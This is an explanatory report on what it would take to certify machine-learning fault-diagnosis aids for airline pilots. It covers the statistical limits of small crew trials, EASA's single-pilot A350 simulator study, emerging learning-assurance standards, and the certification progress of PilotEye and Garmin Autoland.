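Suppose 21 pilots, the number in the JARVIS study, each receive one wrong diagnosis and all respond correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²¹, which is 5% when *p* is about 13%. So at 95% confidence, the trial only rules out failure rates above about 13%, or roughly one pilot in eight. If one pilot had responded wrongly, the limit would be about 21%.

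| Pilots tested, all correct | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

Aircraft certification uses much smaller numbers. A failure with major effects should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, one with hazardous effects once in 10 million, and one with catastrophic effects once in a billion. These rates are per flight hour, so they are not directly comparable with the 13%, which applies only when a pilot has received a wrong diagnosis.

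Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the system misdiagnoses it 2% of the time, and pilots fail to catch 13% of those mistakes. Multiplying these gives one uncaught misdiagnosis in about 38 million hours. This rate would be acceptable if the effects were hazardous but not if they were catastrophic. The trial with 21 pilots supports only the 13% figure, which lowers the rate by less than a factor of ten. The rest of the reduction comes from the rarity of the fault and the accuracy of the system.

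False alarms are a bigger problem because they can happen when nothing is wrong. If the system wrongly diagnoses a failed engine once in 10,000 hours and pilots accept 13% of these diagnoses, they will shut down a healthy engine about once in 77,000 hours. To reduce this to once in 10 million hours, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in 1.3 million hours. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take almost 4 million hours of recorded flights without a false alarm. That is too many for any simulator trial, but a large fleet could record them in a few years.

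Multiplying these rates is safe only if the system and the pilots don't tend to fail on the same cases, but they may well do so. A fault with confusing symptoms is hard for both, and people in Zhang and colleagues' biography experiment were especially likely to accept the AI's wrong answers on hard cases. The trial should therefore use the kinds of wrong diagnosis that the system actually produces, not obvious errors that researchers made up.

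Safety assessments do not normally include a measured probability of pilot error. They assume that the crew will respond correctly if the failure is easy to recognise and the response doesn't require too much work. The two 737 MAX accidents showed how dangerous that assumption can be. A crew trial can show that the assumption is false, but 21 successes are not enough to show that it is safe.

The company has to show by analysis whatever testing doesn't cover. It can take component failure rates from service records, and it can trace the aircraft's wiring and data links to show that one bad input can't produce both a wrong diagnosis and the evidence that seems to confirm it. It also has to show that a wrong diagnosis can't cause a catastrophe by itself, for example because the pilots control the fuel cutoff and check the diagnosis against separate instruments.

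A learned model makes this analysis harder because, if its design is fixed, it makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, whereas a worn part fails at random. The chance of a model error therefore depends on how often flights produce inputs that the model handles badly, and the company can estimate that only from data that represent real flying.

### EASA's trial with one pilot at the controls

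EASA has commissioned simulator trials of system failures, but none involved AI. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 to test a proposal to let one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests.

In the failure scenario, the aircraft was starting to cross the North Atlantic on its way from Munich to San Francisco. One of its two hydraulic systems overheated ten minutes after the captain left to rest. The remaining pilot worked through the ECAM procedure, switched off the pumps and called the captain back. As the captain sat down, the second hydraulic system lost its fluid, leaving the aircraft on its electrical backup. The captain was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after the call to help, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

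The pilots flying alone rated the mental demand of the hydraulic failure at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for a second scenario about a sick passenger. Individual ratings of the hydraulic failure ranged from 0 to 10. The comparison is also less clear because six of the nine captains started helping early, and the researchers had decided not to stop them.

The trial was most useful for revealing problems:

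- Three crews left the thrust reversers out of their landing calculation, although the failure had not affected them. This made London, about an hour further away, the only airport with a long enough runway, while ECAM was advising them to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had done this deliberately.
- One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because of a new alert.
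- Across both scenarios, the pilot flying alone chose a diversion before the captain was back on duty in eight of the 18 runs. The crews later changed four of those choices.

One of the changed choices shows the limits of self-ratings. In the passenger scenario, a pilot headed for Lisbon and did not notice that the airport had closed until he briefed the captain. He still rated his performance during that part of the flight at 7 out of 10.

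Rutten and colleagues measured situation awareness with a questionnaire called SART, which adds a pilot's ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was. In the hydraulic scenario, the returning captains had a median score of 46.9, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been there all along. Rutten and colleagues take this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly. That may be right, but the other pilots' scores could also be lower because they had been doing all the work. Freezing the scenario and asking both pilots the same factual questions, as SAGAT does, would have helped to settle it.

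The crews had little trouble diagnosing the failures because ECAM identified them clearly. Several said that vaguer failures would be harder to diagnose and gave unreliable airspeed as an example, although they thought it very unlikely on an A350. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the situations in which a crew would most need an AI diagnosis.

The report acknowledges that the number of participants "will not have any statistical relevance". All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps, for instance, but by the earlier calculation up to 28% of pilots might not. Small trials are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. A trial with nine crews has a 97% chance of revealing a problem at least once if it affects one crew in three, but only about a 9% chance if it affects one in 100.

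### Assurance standards for machine learning

Aviation engineers make up for the limits of testing conventional software by controlling how they develop it. They trace each function to a written requirement and show that the software meets that requirement. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that this is harder with machine learning, where regulators also have to assess the training data and validation methods.

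EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed an approach to this called learning assurance. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching tests up the other. Learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding checks on the data and the trained model in the middle. Suppose the requirement is to recognise any vane that reads at least 5 degrees too high. Engineers would have to show that the training data include such vanes in every phase of flight, that the trained model recognises them, and that it still does after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.

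A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee began with *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which examines where existing standards fall short. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) reports that the first issue covers models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. The committee wants regulators to accept the standard as a means of compliance. A classifier trained on recordings of known faults would fit that scope, but a detector trained on unlabelled flights might not.

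The standard is late. When a draft went out for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the final version in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and example uses to follow in June 2027. A separate report on human factors, also due at the end of 2026, could matter as much for HF-06 as the standard itself, because engineers can build a model carefully and still present its diagnoses in a way that confuses pilots.

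EASA also plans to fill in its means of compliance using results from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), an EU-funded research project. MLEAP studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative, whether a model will work on cases it hasn't seen, and whether it stays reliable when its inputs change slightly. These are the right questions for a company that must argue that its recorded faults represent real ones, but they don't cover whether a pilot can understand a diagnosis or catch a wrong one.

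### What regulators have certified so far

Regulators do not appear to have certified any machine-learning system that diagnoses faults for pilots. PilotEye, the cockpit product that has come closest to certification, does a simpler job. Made by Daedalean and the American avionics company Avidyne, it uses a camera and a neural network to spot other aircraft, birds and parachutes. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in October 2025 that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation, and that PilotEye had passed two of its four audits.

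Its certification has also taken longer than expected. Avidyne applied in December 2021, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 at the latest. By June 2025, the expected date had moved to the end of that year (AIN (2025)). The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and said that the civil work would continue (Destinus (2026)). No certificate seems to have been announced since.

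PilotEye is an easier case than a diagnostic system. Its makers are seeking approval at development assurance level C, which avoids EASA's initial ban on machine learning at levels A and B. Engineers can test it against aircraft whose positions they know, and a pilot can often check an alert by looking out of the window, but can't check a diagnosis by looking at a vane's internal wiring.

Regulators have certified automation with much more authority than PilotEye. In August 2026, Embraer announced that its Phenom 300EV had become the first light jet certified with Garmin's Emergency Autoland. If the pilot can't fly, the system selects an airport and runway, reports its actions to air traffic control, and lands and stops the aircraft (AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification*). This is a precedent for certifying automation that takes over from an incapacitated pilot, but AVweb does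 not describe the system as AI or machine learning, so it is not a precedent for certifying a learned model that advises an alert pilot.
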